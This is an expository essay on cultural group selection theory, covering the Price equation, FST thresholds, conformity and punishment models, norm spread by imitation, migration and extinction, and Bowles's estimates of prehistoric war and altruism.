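# Cultural Group Selection: Which Values Survive When Societies Compete

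## Norms, groups and selection between them

Cultural group selection is a theory of why the norms of some societies replace those of others. In this literature, a norm is a shared standard of behaviour that group members enforce with disapproval or punishment, such as paying taxes, marrying outside the clan or fighting when the neighbours attack. Norms differ widely between societies, and over the centuries some have spread across continents while others have disappeared. The theory attributes part of this change to competition between groups. A norm can become more common because groups that hold it are more likely than others to survive, grow, attract newcomers or be imitated. This can happen even when obeying the norm does an individual more harm than good.

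The most obvious channel of selection between groups is defeat in war, which ends the losers' way of life, though the losers often survive. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, distinguish the social extinction of a group from its physical extinction. In social extinction, the defeated scatter as refugees and other groups take them in. Selection can also work without fighting, through differences in population growth. If a group's norms lead to larger families or fewer deaths in a famine, it raises more children in those norms, and after enough generations the people who hold them outnumber everyone else.

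Imitation can work faster because it doesn't depend on births and deaths. People copy the customs of a neighbouring group that is visibly doing better, which modellers call payoff-biased imitation. Norms can also spread through selective migration, in which dissatisfied people move to a group that offers a better life and adopt its norms, so that group grows while the one they left shrinks.

### From Darwin to Boyd and Richerson

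Charles Darwin described the core of the idea in *The Descent of Man*. He conceded that a high standard of morality gives a man and his children "slight or no advantage" over the rest of their tribe. But he argued that a tribe with many brave, loyal and sympathetic members would beat most other tribes, and that this too would be natural selection.

The two halves of the argument conflict. If the courageous die in battle more often than the cowards beside them, every tribe should lose its courageous members over the generations, whatever happens between tribes. Economists and biologists call this the free-rider problem. Alex Mesoudi, who studies cultural evolution, illustrates it with a shared kitchen in his tutorial *Model 11*. A housemate who never washes up still eats off clean plates, but if nobody washes up, the dirty dishes soon pile up.

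Many biologists in the first half of the twentieth century explained restraint and self-sacrifice in animals as serving the good of the species, often without asking what would stop a selfish variant from taking over. In 1964 the British biologist W. D. Hamilton offered a different explanation, which biologists call kin selection. On his account, helping can evolve when *rB* > *C*, where *r* is the relatedness between the two animals, *B* is the benefit to the recipient, and *C* is the cost to the helper. In 1966 the American evolutionary biologist George Williams made a forceful general case against group selection. In a review of the field, *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, Smith (2020) credits Hamilton's approach with effectively ending "good of the species" reasoning.

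George Price, an American chemist who took up population genetics in London, revived group selection in a stricter form. In the early 1970s he published an equation that splits any evolutionary change into parts, and it can be used to separate change between groups from change within them. This approach is called multilevel selection, and after Price the useful question was how large each part is. Smith treats multilevel selection and kin selection as two perspectives on one process, though whether they are mathematically equivalent in every case is still in dispute.

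Selection between groups seemed unlikely to work on genes. Migrants bring their genes into the groups they join, so groups of any size soon come to resemble each other, leaving selection between them little variation to act on. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the environmental scientist Peter Richerson argued, in a 1985 book and many later papers, that culture meets the conditions for group selection that genes fail to meet. Migrants cannot change their genes, but they can adopt local customs. Richerson and colleagues point to two forces that push them to do so: conformist transmission, which is a tendency to adopt the most common behaviour more often than its share of the group would predict, and punishment of people who break local norms.

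Smith accepts that cultural groups compete but is less sure about this mechanism. He argues that people often judge norms and redesign them to suit their own interests, and that in doing so they may arrive at rules that benefit the group, particularly when their group is in conflict with another.

### The Price equation for groups

Suppose that some people in a population follow a costly norm of helping their group, and call them cooperators. Let *p* be their share of the whole population and *pⱼ* their share of group *j*. Fitness, written *w*, is the number of people a person contributes to the next period, whether as children raised or as learners won over. The average fitness in group *j* is *wⱼ*, and the average over everybody is *w̄*. Price's equation for groups then reads:

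*w̄* × Δ*p* = Cov(*wⱼ*, *pⱼ*) + E(*wⱼ* × Δ*pⱼ*)

The left side is the change in the cooperators' overall share, Δ*p*, multiplied by average fitness, which only sets the scale. The covariance on the right is the between-group part, which is positive when groups with more cooperators have higher average fitness. The last term is the within-group part, the average change inside the groups, weighted by each group's size and fitness. It is negative when cooperators do worse than the free riders in their own group.

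A group can grow through migration as well as births. *Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection* applies the same equation to migration, in which groups with above-average payoffs gain members from the rest.

A small example shows how the two parts can work in opposite directions. One group of 100 people has 80 cooperators, and another group of 100 has 20. Everyone starts with a fitness of 1 and gains 0.5 times the share of cooperators in their group, because all members benefit from what the cooperators provide. Each cooperator also loses 0.1 by cooperating.

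| | First group | Second group | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at the start | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Cooperators at the start | 80 (80%) | 20 (20%) | 100 (50%) |
| Fitness of a cooperator | 1.30 | 1.00 | |
| Fitness of a free rider | 1.40 | 1.10 | |
| People afterwards | 132 | 108 | 240 |
| Cooperators afterwards | 104 (78.8%) | 20 (18.5%) | 124 (51.7%) |

Free riders do better than cooperators in both groups, and the cooperators' share falls in both. But their share of the whole population rises from 50% to 51.7%, a pattern known as Simpson's paradox. The first group has grown by 32% and the second by only 8%, so a larger share of the population now lives where cooperators are common.

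In the equation, the covariance between the two groups' average fitness (1.32 and 1.08) and their share of cooperators is 0.036, and the within-group term is −0.016. Dividing both by the overall average fitness of 1.2 gives a between-group part of +0.030 and a within-group part of −0.013, which add up to the rise of about 0.017 in the cooperators' share.

Nettle (2020) stresses in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* that the Price equation is an identity. It rewrites a change that has already happened as a sum of parts, so it does not predict future change, and the parts may be different next time. Nettle also warns that DNA copies itself faithfully whatever its content, whereas people forget, simplify and improve what they learn, and tend to do so in consistent directions. In the equation, any difference between what people were shown and what they end up doing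 counts as change in transmission. In the group version, this change is part of the second term, along with any selection within groups.

Nettle simulated how songs change as they are passed on, using 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five old ones. In one run, selection favoured simple songs because learners preferred teachers who sang them. In another, there was no selection because learners picked teachers at random, but they tended to forget the difficult parts. In a third, selection favoured complicated songs because learners preferred teachers who sang them, but the learners forgot even more. Songs became simpler in all three runs, and the curves look almost identical. So we can infer little about why a norm spread from the fact that it did. Anyone who credits competition between groups has to show that groups with the norm did better and that this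 difference contributed to the norm's overall spread.

### How different groups have to be

Cooperators did well in the example because the two groups were so different. The usual measure of difference between groups is *F*ST, which the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced for genes. It is the share of a trait's total variation that lies between groups rather than within them. *F*ST is 0 if every group has the same mix and 1 if each group is uniform but the groups differ. Cultural *F*ST is the same measure applied to norms and beliefs.

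For a trait that a person either has or lacks, the total variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which here is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The variance between groups is the average squared distance of each group's share from the overall share. Both groups lie 0.3 from the overall share, so the variance between them is 0.3² = 0.09, and *F*ST is 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36.

The condition for cooperation to spread follows in a few steps. Write *b* for the benefit (0.5 in the example) and *c* for the cost (0.1):

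- A group's average fitness is 1 + (*b* − *c*)*pⱼ*, so the between-group term equals (*b* − *c*) times the variance between groups.
- Inside a group, cooperators have *c* less fitness than free riders, so the within-group term equals −*c* times the average variance within groups.
- Adding the two gives *b* times the variance between groups, minus *c* times the total variance.

Dividing by the total variance shows that the cooperators' share rises when *b* × *F*ST > *c*. In the example, 0.5 × 0.36 is 0.18, which is above the cost of 0.1. Beheim and Bell (2024), in *Why cultural distance can promote*, credit the result to a 1975 paper by Hamilton and write it as *F*ST > *c*/*b*. For group selection to favor cooperators, the benefit must be more than a hundred times the cost at an *F*ST of 0.01, and more than ten times at 0.1.

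The rule also shows why an initial rise in cooperation may not last. If the two groups in the example continue to grow at the same rates, with no mixing and nothing to renew the difference between them, the cooperators' overall share climbs for eight generations, to about 59%, and then starts to fall. By then the first group makes up 84% of the population and contains most of the remaining variation, and *F*ST has dropped to 0.19, just below the threshold of 0.2 for these costs and benefits. Selection between groups reduces the differences it depends on, so cooperation lasts only if something keeps making groups different or keeps free riders from gaining inside them.

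Migration reduces the differences between groups faster. If 15% of each group changes places with people from the other before the first round, and everyone keeps their old habits, the groups then have 71% and 29% cooperators. *F*ST falls from 0.36 to about 0.18, and the cooperators' overall share shrinks slightly instead of growing. If the same people move but adopt the habits of their new neighbours, in the proportions they find there, the groups stay at 80% and 20%, and cooperation spreads as before. Only the first case is possible with genes. The second is an idealised version of what Boyd and Richerson claim for culture.

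Real groups may come closer to the second case than genetics would suggest. *How culture shapes choices related to fertility and mortality*, a study of the language border in Switzerland, found stable cultural differences in choices about health and fertility between populations that seem nearly identical genetically. Bell, Richerson and McElreath (2009), in *Culture rather than genes provides greater scope*, compared neighbouring groups on both measures and concluded that selection on large groups is more plausible for culture. Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, put cultural *F*ST at about ten times the relevant genetic estimates. These figures show how much room there is for group selection, but not whether it took place, because *F*ST doesn't measure whether the groups competed or which of them won.

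The rule holds only in what modellers call the additive case, where a cooperator's cost and contribution stay the same however many others cooperate. Many norms don't fit this case. Beheim and Bell give the example of jumping a queue, which brings angry sanctions where it is rare but may be how people take turns where it is common. When payoffs depend on what others do, the threshold also depends on the kind of interaction and on how common the norm is in the whole population.

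A higher *F*ST still helps the better norm to spread when everyone gains from living among its followers but following it is worthwhile only if enough others do. The standard illustration is a hunt in which a stag feeds everyone well but a lone stag hunter goes hungry. But when the choice between norms is nearly arbitrary, like which side of the road to drive on, a high *F*ST slows the move to a common standard, because some groups stay coordinated on the minority practice even as it declines elsewhere. Beheim and Bell show that strong separation can also leave people in specialised roles, such as traders and craftsmen, stuck among their own kind when they would benefit from meeting people unlike themselves. They take this as a challenge to the common assumption that greater cultural distance goes with more warfare and more favouritism towards one's own group.

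### Fitness and worth

"Fit" here means only "spreads". Nettle measures a person's cultural fitness only by the number of people that person influences. Likewise, the results in the worked example's table don't depend on what the cooperators were doing. Their norm would rise from 50% to 51.7% whether they were digging a communal well or raiding a third group, each at a personal loss of 0.1, for plunder that their whole group enjoyed.

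The term "group-beneficial", common in the literature, means that a norm raises the average payoff of a group's members. Harm to outsiders doesn't count, and the average can rise even if some members are much worse off. A norm that holds a fifth of the members in bondage is group-beneficial in this sense if the rest gain more in total than the bonded lose. When a norm spreads through population growth, its success doesn't depend even on average well-being, since a miserable population can outnumber a contented one.

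Darwin conflated a group's success with its moral worth. He described selection between groups as an advance in the standard of morality, but the qualities he listed were patriotism, fidelity, obedience, courage and sympathy, most of which would be very useful to an army of conquest.

The norms that help groups survive may also tend to be good ones. Groups whose members keep promises and share in hard times probably tend to outlast groups whose members cheat each other, and most people would call those norms good for reasons unrelated to competition. A norm's survival is therefore some evidence that it is good, but how much depends on how it spread. When people move to live under a norm, their preference counts in its favour, as it does to a lesser degree when people copy a norm from a prosperous neighbour. Even this evidence is weak, because migrants may come for the wages and merely accept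 the norms, imitators may copy a custom that had nothing to do with their neighbour's wealth, and those who cannot leave have no influence on the result. There is no such evidence of preference for a norm that spread by conquest or because its holders had more children.

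## Models of stable norms that spread by imitation and migration

Because selection and migration both reduce the differences between groups, Boyd and Richerson first looked for forces that keep neighbouring groups different while people move between them. They then worked out how one group's norm could replace the others.

### What keeps neighbours different

Their first candidate was conformist transmission. In the simplest version in their 1985 book, *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*, each learner observes three people. If learners copied one of the three at random, a norm that 60% of the group follow would stay at about 60%. Conformists lean towards whatever the majority of the three do. Let *p* be the share of the group that follows the norm, and let *D* be the strength of the lean, from 0 for random copying to 1 for learners who always side with the majority. After one round of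 learning the share is:

*p*′ = *p* + *D* × *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1)

The last bracket is positive when more than half the group follows the norm and negative when less than half does, so the more common behavior spreads. The table shows two groups that start close together, with *D* set to 0.5.

| Round | First group | Second group | *F*ST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60.0% | 40.0% | 0.04 |
| 1 | 62.4% | 37.6% | 0.06 |
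| 2 | 65.3% | 34.7% | 0.09 |
| 3 | 68.8% | 31.2% | 0.14 |
| 4 | 72.8% | 27.2% | 0.21 |
| 5 | 77.3% | 22.7% | 0.30 |

Suppose that after every round 5% of each group swap places with people from the other group and keep their old habits. Without conformity, the gap between the groups would shrink by a tenth each round and soon disappear. With conformity, the groups settle at about 87% and 13%, an *F*ST of 0.56. But if more than about 7% swap places each round, even the slightest imbalance leads both groups to adopt the same norm. Almost every dispute about these models concerns the strength of learning relative to the amount of mixing.

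Henrich and Boyd (1998), in *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*, ask what kind of learning natural selection would have given people. Copying the majority can help a learner who can't tell useful behaviours from useless ones, because the useful ones tend to be more common. It works badly when the environment changes over time. Manning, Thompson and Morgan (2024), in *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors, is predicted to sustain cultural variation*, describe simulations by Whitehead and Richerson in which conformity could strengthen without limit. Conformity grew while conditions were stable, and when they changed, the population couldn't abandon its old behaviours and tended towards extinction.

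The other proposed explanation for stable norms was punishment. Suppose a person loses 1 unit by following a norm but can expect to lose 2 units to angry neighbours by breaking it. Everybody then does better by complying. This is true whether the norm helps or harms the group, so the neighbours could be enforcing a duty to repair the irrigation channel or a duty to avenge a murdered cousin.

It is harder to explain why people punish norm-breakers. Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that punishers provide a public good, so people who cooperate but don't punish can benefit while leaving the unpleasant work to others. If punishing brings private benefits, punishers may become more common at first, but only up to a modest frequency. Boyd and Richerson (1992) considered a stricter strategy, in which people obey the norm and punish both those who break it and those who fail to punish. When nearly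 everyone does this, nobody gains by stopping, and the group can sustain any behaviour, including one that hurts every member. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *Rapid cultural adaptation can facilitate the evolution of large-scale cooperation*, describe the range of possible behaviours as running from "ruthless spite to prosocial cooperation".

*Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (2015) questions the assumption that real people punish those who merely fail to punish. It also notes that Boyd and Richerson had already found an outcome with substantial cooperation before they added this assumption. If modest punishment is enough, competition between groups may not be needed to explain cooperation.

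### Selection among stable norms

If punishment can sustain almost any norm, it can't explain why useful norms are so common. Boyd and Richerson proposed that groups settle on different self-sustaining norms, and competition then selects among the groups. The Cultural Evolution Society, which teaches the idea in an online module, classifies it as equilibrium selection.

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich give a compact version of the model. Let *x* be the share of a group that follows a new norm. The payoffs are:

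- for people who keep the old norm, 1 + *gx*
- for people who follow the new one, 1 + *gx* + *s*(*x* − *t*)

Here *g* is the benefit that the new norm brings to everyone in the group, and *s* is how much it matters to do as the neighbours do. The threshold *t* is the share above which followers of the new norm do better than the rest. Each person then meets someone, compares payoffs and copies that person's norm with a probability of one half, adjusted up or down by β/2 times the difference in payoff. Within a group, the share of followers changes in each round by

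Δ*x* = β*s* × *x*(1 − *x*)(*x* − *t*)

Everyone in the group gets the benefit *g* whichever norm they follow, so it gives nobody a reason to switch and does not affect the threshold. The new norm dies out below the threshold, however good it would be for the group, and takes over above it.

Selection among stable norms avoids the usual objection to group selection, which, as Richerson and colleagues stress, applies to altruistic traits. When each norm benefits its followers once it is common, people gain by following whichever norm is common in their group. Imitation then restores the differences between groups after each wave of migrants, so selection between groups no longer has to be faster than a steady loss within them.

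The amount of variation that persists between groups depends on how strongly payoffs influence whom people copy. Boyd and colleagues simulated 500 groups of 100 people who, 2% of the time, looked outside their own group for someone to copy. Everyone in half of the groups started with one norm, and everyone in the other half started with another. The share of variation that lay between groups fell from 1 to about 0.2 when payoffs had a weak influence on copying, but only to about 0.8 when the influence was strong. Larger groups lowered the 0.2 figure, which depended on chance differences between small groups, but left the 0.8 figure almost unchanged.

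Because payoffs work against a rare norm, the first group to cross the threshold needs an accident. In a small group, chance may be enough. Boyd and colleagues also imagine a lakeside village where a few low-status men fish together as a cooperative. The weather changes, fish become the main source of protein, and the fishermen become the people everyone wants to imitate. Villagers who copy their fishing may also pick up their habit of cooperating. A shared shock can also change the norms of a whole nation. Defeat in the Second World War seems to have moved Japan from a militaristic morality to a more pacifist one, but Boyd and colleagues note that Japan could have won the Battle of Midway, and the Japanese might then have learned that militarism works.

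### Extinction and resettlement

In Boyd and Richerson's 1990 model, groups sometimes fail, and people from a surviving group settle the empty territory. A norm spreads if groups that hold it fail less often. Its spread also depends on where the settlers come from. If they all come from one group, its norm starts out as common in the new settlement as it was in the old one. If they came from fifty groups of which only one held the new norm, that norm would start at 2%, far below any likely threshold, and would disappear.

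Boyd and colleagues later simulated this with 50 groups of 1,000 people, starting with the new norm in only one group. A group in which nobody held the norm had a 1.5% chance of failing each year, chosen to roughly match the record of tribal societies, and a group in which everybody held it never failed. Without random variation, a norm with this advantage would take about 260 years to spread from one group in fifty to half of them, and about 400 years to reach nine in ten. The speed depends on how often groups fail and hardly at all on their size.

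In this simulation *g* was zero, so the new norm did not raise anyone's payoff and spread only because groups with it survived. Boyd and colleagues expect very similar dynamics if failures are random but groups with the norm grow faster and settle more land, or if those groups tend to win wars. Extinction therefore favours norms that keep a group in existence, even if they don't make its members better off.

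### Copying prosperous neighbours

Norms can spread between groups by imitation without any group failing. *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* (Boyd and Richerson, 2002) models people who compare payoffs with members of neighbouring groups as well as their own. If one group settles on a norm that makes everyone in it richer, people in neighbouring groups copy them. Once the number of people following the norm in a neighbouring group passes a threshold, payoffs within that group also favour it, and the norm starts to spread to the next group in the same way.

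A norm that one group holds spreads to others only if people's outside contacts are concentrated on a few neighbours. When people copy outsiders from anywhere in the population, the norm's followers are too thinly spread to bring any other group to its threshold. Boyd and colleagues report that the norm then stays where it began, and that outsiders continue to imitate its holders without lasting effect.

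Suppose that, with the payoffs above, a group with a threshold of 40% lies between a neighbour where everyone follows the new norm and one where no one does. Let *s* and β both be 0.5, and let people look to each neighbour 2% of the time. If the new norm brings no general benefit (*g* = 0), its share in the middle group climbs to about 17% and stops there, because local payoffs offset the copying from the first neighbour. If the norm doubles the basic payoff when everyone follows it (*g* = 1), copying carries the group over the threshold in about a hundred rounds, and the norm then spreads without outside influence. A round is the interval at which people reconsider their behaviour, so a hundred rounds would take a century if they do so every year and less than a decade if they do so every month.

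A norm has to be visible to spread by imitation. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* contrasts radio, which neighbours can notice from the antennas on the boats, with a good bookkeeping system, which they might never see. Bookkeeping can still spread if groups that lack it fail. Imitation also favours norms with a low threshold and a large benefit to the average member. As Boyd and Richerson emphasise, it allows norms from different groups to combine, so a village could take its marriage rules from one neighbour and its irrigation rules from another. By contrast, a group that takes over empty land brings all of its customs, good and bad.

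It isn't obvious that this should count as group selection. In *Boyd and Richerson's group selection*, the economist Jason Collins (2012) discusses an example in which some people drink too much because they discount the future. Puritans discourage drinking by disapproving of it, so a group of puritans drinks less and does better as a whole than a group of tolerant people. Members of tolerant groups copy successful puritans, and puritanism spreads. Collins asks why it would spread within its new group unless it benefited the individuals who adopted it. If it does benefit them, he argues, Boyd and Richerson are describing individual advantage. He adds that they never separate the change into individual and group levels, even though they introduce the subject with the Price equation. He prefers to call the approach "cultural group dynamics".

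One reply relies on the definition of cultural group selection in *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine*, which requires only that groups differ culturally and that some of these differences spread between groups more than others. Imitation qualifies under this definition, along with survival, but Collins could fairly answer that the definition is too loose.

A better reply is that, in the model itself, early imitators are worse off for copying. In the example above, the first person in the middle group to adopt the new norm gets a payoff of 0.8, while others in the group who kept the old one get 1. Early imitators copy the people in the next group because those people are rich, but that wealth comes from a group-wide benefit that imitators can't take back to their own group. Until the threshold, then, differences between groups spread the norm even though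 individual payoffs work against it. Collins is right about what happens past the threshold, where the norm spreads because adopters get higher payoffs. A Price equation for the whole process would put much of the total change in the within-group term.

### Moving to a better society

In *Voting with Your Feet* (2009), Boyd and Richerson model selective migration, in which people leave poorer, more violent and less just societies for better ones. The outcome depends on how well the host society absorbs newcomers. When local learning is strong enough to keep the societies distinct, the more attractive norm always ends up with the larger share of people but never eliminates the other. For example, suppose 2% of the less attractive society leave each year for the other, and 1% move in the opposite direction for marriage, work or family. If all the migrants adopt the local norm, the flows balance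 when the attractive society has two thirds of the people. Starting from equal sizes, it gets halfway to that share in about 23 years, much faster than in the extinction example. When migrants arrive faster than the society can absorb them, they may bring enough of their old norm to change the society's own, and the outcome then depends on each society's initial size as well as its attractiveness.

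Migration favours norms that outsiders want to live under. Experimenters have since tested a small version of this process by letting volunteers choose between institutions. It works only for societies that let people in, so a norm that made life excellent but required closed borders would not spread this way.

### Why punishing gets cheaper

The models so far mostly assume that following a norm benefits the individual when the norm is common. In *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003) examined whether competition between groups could sustain punishment that lowers the punisher's own payoff and brings no private reward. Their model has defectors, cooperators who never punish, and punishers who cooperate and punish defectors. Cooperation only helps the group win occasional contests and does not directly raise anyone's payoff. The contests are a simple form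 of war in which a copy of the winning group replaces the loser.

Mesoudi's tutorial, *Model 11*, rebuilds the model. In this version, cooperating lowers a person's payoff by 0.2. In a group of *n* people, each punisher takes 0.8/*n* from every defector and loses 0.2/*n* for each defector punished. In a group of four with two punishers and two defectors, the punishers end up with 0.7 and the defectors with 0.6. In a large group of only these two types, punishers do better than defectors once they make up more than 40% of the group.

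Cooperators who don't punish do better than punishers, but only slightly when almost everyone cooperates. They save 0.2 times the share of defectors, which is about 0.006 in a group of 32 with one defector. A defector saves the full 0.2 by not cooperating, however few other defectors there are. Non-punishers therefore replace punishers very slowly in a peaceful, cooperative group. If they eventually become so common that defectors return, the group starts to lose contests, and a group that still has plenty of punishers may replace it. Selection between groups has to make up for only the small disadvantage of punishing, which is far easier than making up for the whole disadvantage of cooperating. In Henrich and Boyd's 2001 model, even a weak tendency to conform can likewise outweigh the small disadvantage of punishing.

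Mesoudi starts with one group of punishers among 127 groups of defectors and gives each pair of groups a 1.5% chance of a contest per round. With 32 people per group, about 70% of the population cooperates over the second half of the run. Turning off one part of the model at a time shows how much this level of cooperation depends on each part.

| Groups of 32 | Share cooperating |
|---|---|
| All parts of the model | 70% |
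| No punishment | 10% |
| No contests between groups | 16% |
| Mixing between groups raised from 1% to 5% | 42% |

These are single runs, so the exact figures would vary, but the pattern agrees with what Boyd, Gintis and colleagues found. Punishment and contests each do little to sustain cooperation alone, and a modest increase in mixing greatly reduces it.

The biologist Laurent Lehmann and colleagues suspected that the result came from a shortcut in the model. Because punishers always cooperate, anyone who copies one trait gets both. They had found, in a genetic model, that punishment evolved only when the two traits were closely linked. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich reran the simulation with people copying whether to cooperate from one person and whether to punish from another. Punishment survived without the shortcut, but only when payoffs had a strong influence on copying compared with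 migration.

### How well the assumptions hold up

Lehmann and Marcus Feldman also challenged the role of conformity. In their model, people form new groups at random each generation, copy each other within the group, and then mix completely. Conformity then makes it harder for a rare altruistic norm to spread. A group that happens to have many altruists may do well, but its members scatter among strangers, where altruists are a minority and conformity works against them. Boyd and colleagues don't dispute the mathematics, but reply that real groups last, and that a lasting group can keep a norm that is rare everywhere else.

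Later simulations suggest that whether conformity helps cooperation depends on how groups compete. Molleman, Quiñones and Weissing (2013), in *Cultural evolution of cooperation*, compared groups that replace each other with groups that pass on their norms by contagion. Conformity could help cooperation under replacement, but hampered or even prevented cooperation under contagion. This is because a group that replaces another brings a majority that already follows its norm, and conformity protects that majority. A norm that enters by contagion starts in the minority, so conformity works against it, as in the first table, where a norm at 40% fell below 23% in five rounds. Conformity can therefore keep groups different but also stop better norms from spreading between them by imitation.

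*The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* describes a cancellation effect that makes costly cooperation harder to evolve, though not impossible. If groups compete mainly with their neighbours, and cooperative groups tend to have cooperative neighbours, then cooperative groups use much of their strength against each other. This is a problem for norms that spread by replacement. Imitation largely avoids it, since a neighbour can copy a norm without losing anything, and in the 2002 model the norm spreads because neighbours are in close contact.

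Boyd and colleagues think the evidence supports their central assumption, that people learn local norms fast enough to overcome mixing between groups. New practices often take over a whole community in less than a generation, and groups of a few thousand people who live a few kilometres apart can have mutually unintelligible languages and strikingly different moral systems. The differences between neighbouring groups are more persuasive evidence than the fast changes, many of which come from research on innovations, public health and business. A useful tool or treatment may benefit people from the first day, whatever their neighbours do, so practices of this kind spread quickly but don't maintain differences between groups.

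The evidence on conformity is weaker than its role in the theory suggests. Manning and colleagues cite experiments with mixed results on whether adults conform. In one study, three- and four-year-olds went against the majority unless it was unanimous, while seven-year-olds conformed strongly. Researchers have also reported conformity in primates, birds and even fruit flies, none of which have anything like the lasting variety of human customs. If conformity were enough to produce that variety, these animals should have more of it.

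Manning and colleagues also modelled a behaviour that varies along a scale, such as how much to give to a common fund. Learners combine what they observe with a slight shared bias towards a particular value. With conformity alone, every group eventually drifts to the value that the bias favours. If people also observe successful behaviour more often, each group ends up at a weighted average of the favoured value and the locally best one, wherever it started, so groups end up different only if their environments differ. For example, if the bias favours 0, the best value is 6 and payoffs have twice the weight of the bias, a group that starts at 1 and a group that starts at 9 both end at 4.

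The result changed when Manning and colleagues added norm reinforcement, their term for any arrangement that makes people better off when they follow their group's norms, whether through punishment, reward or easier dealings with other members. They applied it to markers of membership such as dress and accent. A good marker has to be typical of one's own group and unusual in others, so the groups' markers diverge. In one run with two groups, one group's marker crossed the value that everyone's bias favoured as it moved away from the other's. The differences then lasted indefinitely unless the shared bias was strong enough to pull all the groups together, and lasting differences were more likely when there were more groups.

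This supports the idea that enforcement does more than conformity to keep groups distinct, but only for markers. Manning and colleagues don't expect reinforcement to preserve differences in behaviour that has practical consequences, like how a village shares its water. They predict that groups would still reach the compromise between bias and payoffs, just more slowly. That seems to contradict Boyd and Richerson's 1992 result, in which punishment can stabilise anything, but the two make different assumptions about the standard that people enforce. Manning and colleagues assume that it changes with the group's behaviour, so if everyone becomes a little less generous, a little less generosity becomes the rule. In the 1992 model the rule is fixed, and anyone who falls short of it is punished. A group that writes its rules down or regards them as sacred may be closer to the 1992 model than one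 that enforces whatever people currently do.

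## Models of war between groups

In the war model of Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, groups fought at a fixed rate. Samuel Bowles, an economist who worked on that model, later asked how often prehistoric people fought and whether that was enough for self-sacrifice to spread. He asked this about genes, the harder case for group selection, but the same math applies to any disposition that children acquire from their parents. Bowles expects group selection to work more strongly on culture.

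### How sharing makes altruism cheaper

An altruist who gives up an amount *c* to help the group raises fewer children than a selfish neighbour. In *Group Competition, Reproductive Leveling, and the Evolution of Human Altruism*, Bowles (2006) argues that human customs he calls reproductive levelling shrink this disadvantage. For example, foragers share food well beyond the family, and monogamy limits how many more children the most successful men can have than everyone else. If a group pools a share *L* of what each member gets and divides it equally, an altruist falls behind by only (1 − *L*)*c*.

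Competition between groups works in the altruist's favour. In each generation a group has a probability *k* of facing a contest for survival, either against another group or against a disaster such as a drought. Losing groups disappear, and each winner splits in two to fill an empty territory as well as its own. Let *a* measure how steeply a group's chance of survival rises with its share of altruists. In large groups, altruism spreads when

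*F*ST / (1 − *F*ST) > (1 − *L*)*c* / (2*ka*)

The left side is the variance between groups divided by the variance within them. The right side is altruists' disadvantage within their group divided by the growth they bring to it. The 2 appears because the winning group ends up with two territories and the losing group with none.

Bowles estimated most of these terms from studies of recent foragers. The median *F*ST was 0.076, he inferred from food sharing that *L* was about two thirds, and the land that groups lost in war had the same effect as one all-or-nothing contest every seven generations. Nobody can measure *a*, so he tried two values. At the lower one, ½, a group without altruists survives a contest a quarter of the time, and a group of only altruists survives three quarters of the time. Without pooling, altruism could then spread only if it reduced a person's fitness by less than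 about 1.2%. Pooling two thirds raises the limit to 3.5%. In an alliance of five bands, with 32 people of breeding age, the limit is 5.3%, because altruists in a small group get back some of the benefit they create.

Bowles takes the norm of levelling as given and assumes that each member gains by following it. But a hunter who brings home more than the others gives up more than he gets back, so levelling would have to be enforced in many groups. On this account the norm of sharing comes first, and an inherited disposition to help can then evolve.

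### How many people died in war

In the 2006 paper, Bowles estimated that war caused 13% of all deaths among foragers in the archaeological record and 15% in ethnographic studies. The figure for men in Europe and the United States in the 20th century was below 1%. *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?* (Bowles 2009) used a new sample that excluded farmers, herders and hunters on horseback. The average across its 15 archaeological and 8 ethnographic entries was 14%, but the entries varied widely. One burial site in Nubia gave 46%, another nearby gave 3%, and Gobero in Niger gave zero. The ethnographic entries ranged from 4% for the Anbara of northern Australia to 30% for the Ache of Paraguay.

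Most of this violence probably consisted of ambushes and revenge killings, and few groups lost everything at once. To fit this pattern into his model, Bowles converts the deaths into an equivalent number of all-or-nothing contests. If groups lose half their contests and everyone on the losing side dies, a war death rate of 14% corresponds to a contest in 28% of generations.

The more altruism lowers an altruist's fitness, the more war the model needs for altruism to spread. A 3% reduction is large enough that, without competition between groups, altruists would fall from 90% of a group to 10% in about 150 generations. In groups with 26 people in each generation and an *F*ST of 0.075, the median between ethnic groups, altruism can spread despite this reduction if war causes 3% of deaths and *a* is 2, the value Bowles used in 2009. At that value, a group with ten percentage points fewer altruists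 than its enemy can expect 1.5 times as many deaths. If *a* is only ½, the lower value from 2006, war has to cause about 13% of deaths, and the estimated average of 14% is barely enough.

The best data come from Arnhem Land in northern Australia, where researchers have measured war deaths and genetic differences among neighbouring foragers (*F*ST = 0.04). The table gives the greatest loss of fitness to altruists at which altruism could still spread, calculated from the same formula with Bowles's value of *a* and then with the lower value.

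| People | Share of deaths due to war | Highest cost if *a* = 2 | Highest cost if *a* = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murngin | 20.7% | 13.3% | 3.3% |
| Tiwi | 10.0% | 6.4% | 1.6% |
| Anbara | 4.5% | 2.9% | 0.7% |

The amount of war matters less for the spread of a warrior's courage than it appears from the table. Bowles imagines a warrior who dies in every war his group loses, as everyone else in the group does, and in one out of five of the wars it wins. More war increases his extra risk and his group's gain from his courage in the same proportion, so the frequency of war cancels out. Whether his courage spreads then depends on how different the groups are and how much warriors affect the result. In Arnhem Land, such courage would spread if *a* were 2 but not if it were ½, however many wars people fought. The death rate matters more when altruism also puts people at a disadvantage in peacetime,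 for example when they share food in a famine.

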